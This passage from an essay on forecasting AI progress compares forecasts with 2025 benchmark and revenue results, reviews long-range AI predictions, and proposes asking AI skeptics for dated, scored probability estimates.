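This milestone favours people who expected fast progress, because it arrived much earlier than the surveyed experts predicted. The experts also predicted that robots would succeed at laundry too soon, so a timeline for that task would favour skeptics about household robots.

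### Which way the forecasts miss

Forecasts made only a year ahead have done much better. AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends to the public, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the results.

| Measure | Level when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
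| RE-Bench, open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
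| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were too low. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and knowing that it had raised the FrontierMath score to 24% helped some respondents. The respondents were also unusual in that half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this soonest were no more accurate than the rest, so optimism alone doesn't explain the good results.

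The largest error in the benchmark forecasts was on Cybench. Some respondents who explained their low forecasts had argued that the test looked hard instead of extending the trend. Skeptics' objections usually take this form, and here it made the forecasts worse. Other respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores.

These results make it harder for objections to be useful for forecasting. In the best planning and mathematics cases, critics changed their objection about 11 months before models succeeded, and people who follow the scores already forecast them fairly well that far ahead. Forecasts for several years ahead have been much worse, but critics haven't narrowed their objections that early.

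The revenue forecast for 2025 was only about half the actual figure, which contradicts the common claim that forecasters underestimate AI's capabilities and overestimate its practical use. The forecast was low partly because OpenAI's share of the baseline dated from August 2024, but even threefold growth from a corrected baseline of $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports on her blog Planned Obsolescence that her own benchmark forecasts were mostly too high and her revenue forecast was much too low.

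Some other measures of AI's effects lagged behind expectations. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research. Its later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, reports that OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but that its valuation rose more slowly than in the scenario. AI also sped up research on AI software less than the project had expected. All three are signs that people are putting AI to use, but the forecasts missed in different directions, so a forecaster can't apply the same correction to every forecast of AI's impact.

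The tournament's participants were cautious about AI but not about technology in general. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did.

### Old forecasts and vague words

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to find out how accurate forecasts made ten or more years ahead have been. He concluded in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that we can learn little about this from old forecasts. Many are too vague to judge, few include probabilities, and forecasters often had little reason to try to be accurate. Most also lack a baseline, such as a trend line, that would show how hard the question was.

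One of his examples is a 1964 prediction that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. Nobody can judge whether it came true without knowing how accurate a forecast must be to count as reliable. Skeptics who call AI models unreliable also don't say how accurate a model would have to be.

The sample of forecasters can also mislead. In an earlier review of AI predictions, Muehlhauser (2016) found that about 70% of a well-known collection of 65 forecasts came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a close-knit set of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger had interviewed. Patterns in such a collection may reflect who gathered it more than the views of experts in general. He also found that early optimism was less universal than people remember. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought that machines with adult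 human intelligence were more than 50 years away.

Precise wording can also make a forecast exclude an event that seems to be just what it was about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count because both models had already been released.

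### Asking skeptics for probabilities

Researchers have also surveyed experts about their objections, but without asking how long they expect those objections to hold. Between November 2024 and January 2025, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues asked 303 researchers what current systems lacked (*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, 2025). Reasoning was the most common answer, at 59%, followed by planning at 58% and adaptability at 55%. Only 32% chose problem solving. Repeating the question each year would show whether these shares fell.

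AI Digest was collecting its forecasts for 2025 at about the same time. Its respondents could think that models reasoned badly and still predict a score of 40% on FrontierMath. A skeptic could name a task that models can't do and then estimate the chance that they will do it by a certain date.

At a 1961 panel discussion that Muehlhauser describes, Marvin Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 computer would eventually read handwriting faster than a person. The physicist John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, saw that such bets need dates and replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

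Cotra's forecasts for 2026 come close to the combined method because they are objections with dates and probabilities attached, even though she expects rapid progress. She lists five tasks that she was fairly sure AI couldn't do at the start of the year, and gives each about an 80% chance of being possible by the end. She gives five harder tasks in the same five areas about a 20% chance each. In logistics, for example, the easier task is organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests and the harder one is organising a wedding for 100.

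AI has probably now done both of her mathematics tasks. The easier one was to solve the hardest problem at the 2026 Olympiad, which the systems with full marks must have done. The harder one was to write, from scratch, a paper that a leading journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science could publish. Claude's 3-SAT algorithm would surely interest such a journal, though people may have helped to write it up. One success among the five tasks she put at 20% is no evidence of bad judgement, since she expected AI to do about one of them. To assess her forecasts, a judge would have to score all ten tasks at the end of December.

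To use this method with committed skeptics, organisers could ask each of them for the least impressive task they doubt AI will do soon, as Yudkowsky asked his panel. They would agree on a success rate and a judge, then ask for the chance that a model will pass within one, two and five years. They would repeat the question every six months in the same words. They would also have to keep the same format, because the answers AI Impacts received depended heavily on whether people gave years or probabilities.

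Skeptics' probability estimates could reveal changes in their views that don't show up in their ordinary objections. Suppose a skeptic calls models unreliable at some task for a whole year, but over that year raises the chance of models passing within two years from 5% to 15% and then to 40%. The odds more than triple each time, and another increase of that size would bring the estimate to about 70%. A forecaster should move to 70% early only if the skeptic's record shows a habit of reacting too slowly, because the estimates of someone who immediately accounts for all the news are as likely to be too high as too low.

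Scoring would also discourage exaggeration. A skeptic who privately believes there is a 20% chance can expect a better Brier score by saying so (0.16) than by saying zero (0.20). A wager reveals less about what a skeptic believes. When Caplan bet at even odds, he showed only that he thought AI had less than an even chance of passing his exams, and his estimate could have been 5% or 45%.

Some skeptics would refuse to take part. Zitron avoids attaching dates to his claims, and a critic with a large audience may have more to lose from a bad score than to gain from a good one. Organisers could pay people to take part, but those who accepted would probably be more careful than the average critic. The organisers should also publish the refusals, so that readers don't assume the participants represent skeptics in general.

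To test whether the skeptics' answers help, ordinary forecasters would estimate the same tasks without seeing the skeptics' numbers, then revise their estimates after seeing them. The answers would have helped if the revised estimates scored better than the original ones and also beat a trend line where one existed. They are most likely to help on tasks without a benchmark, such as the wedding, because there is no score to extrapolate and a person who has watched models fail may know how close they came to succeeding.
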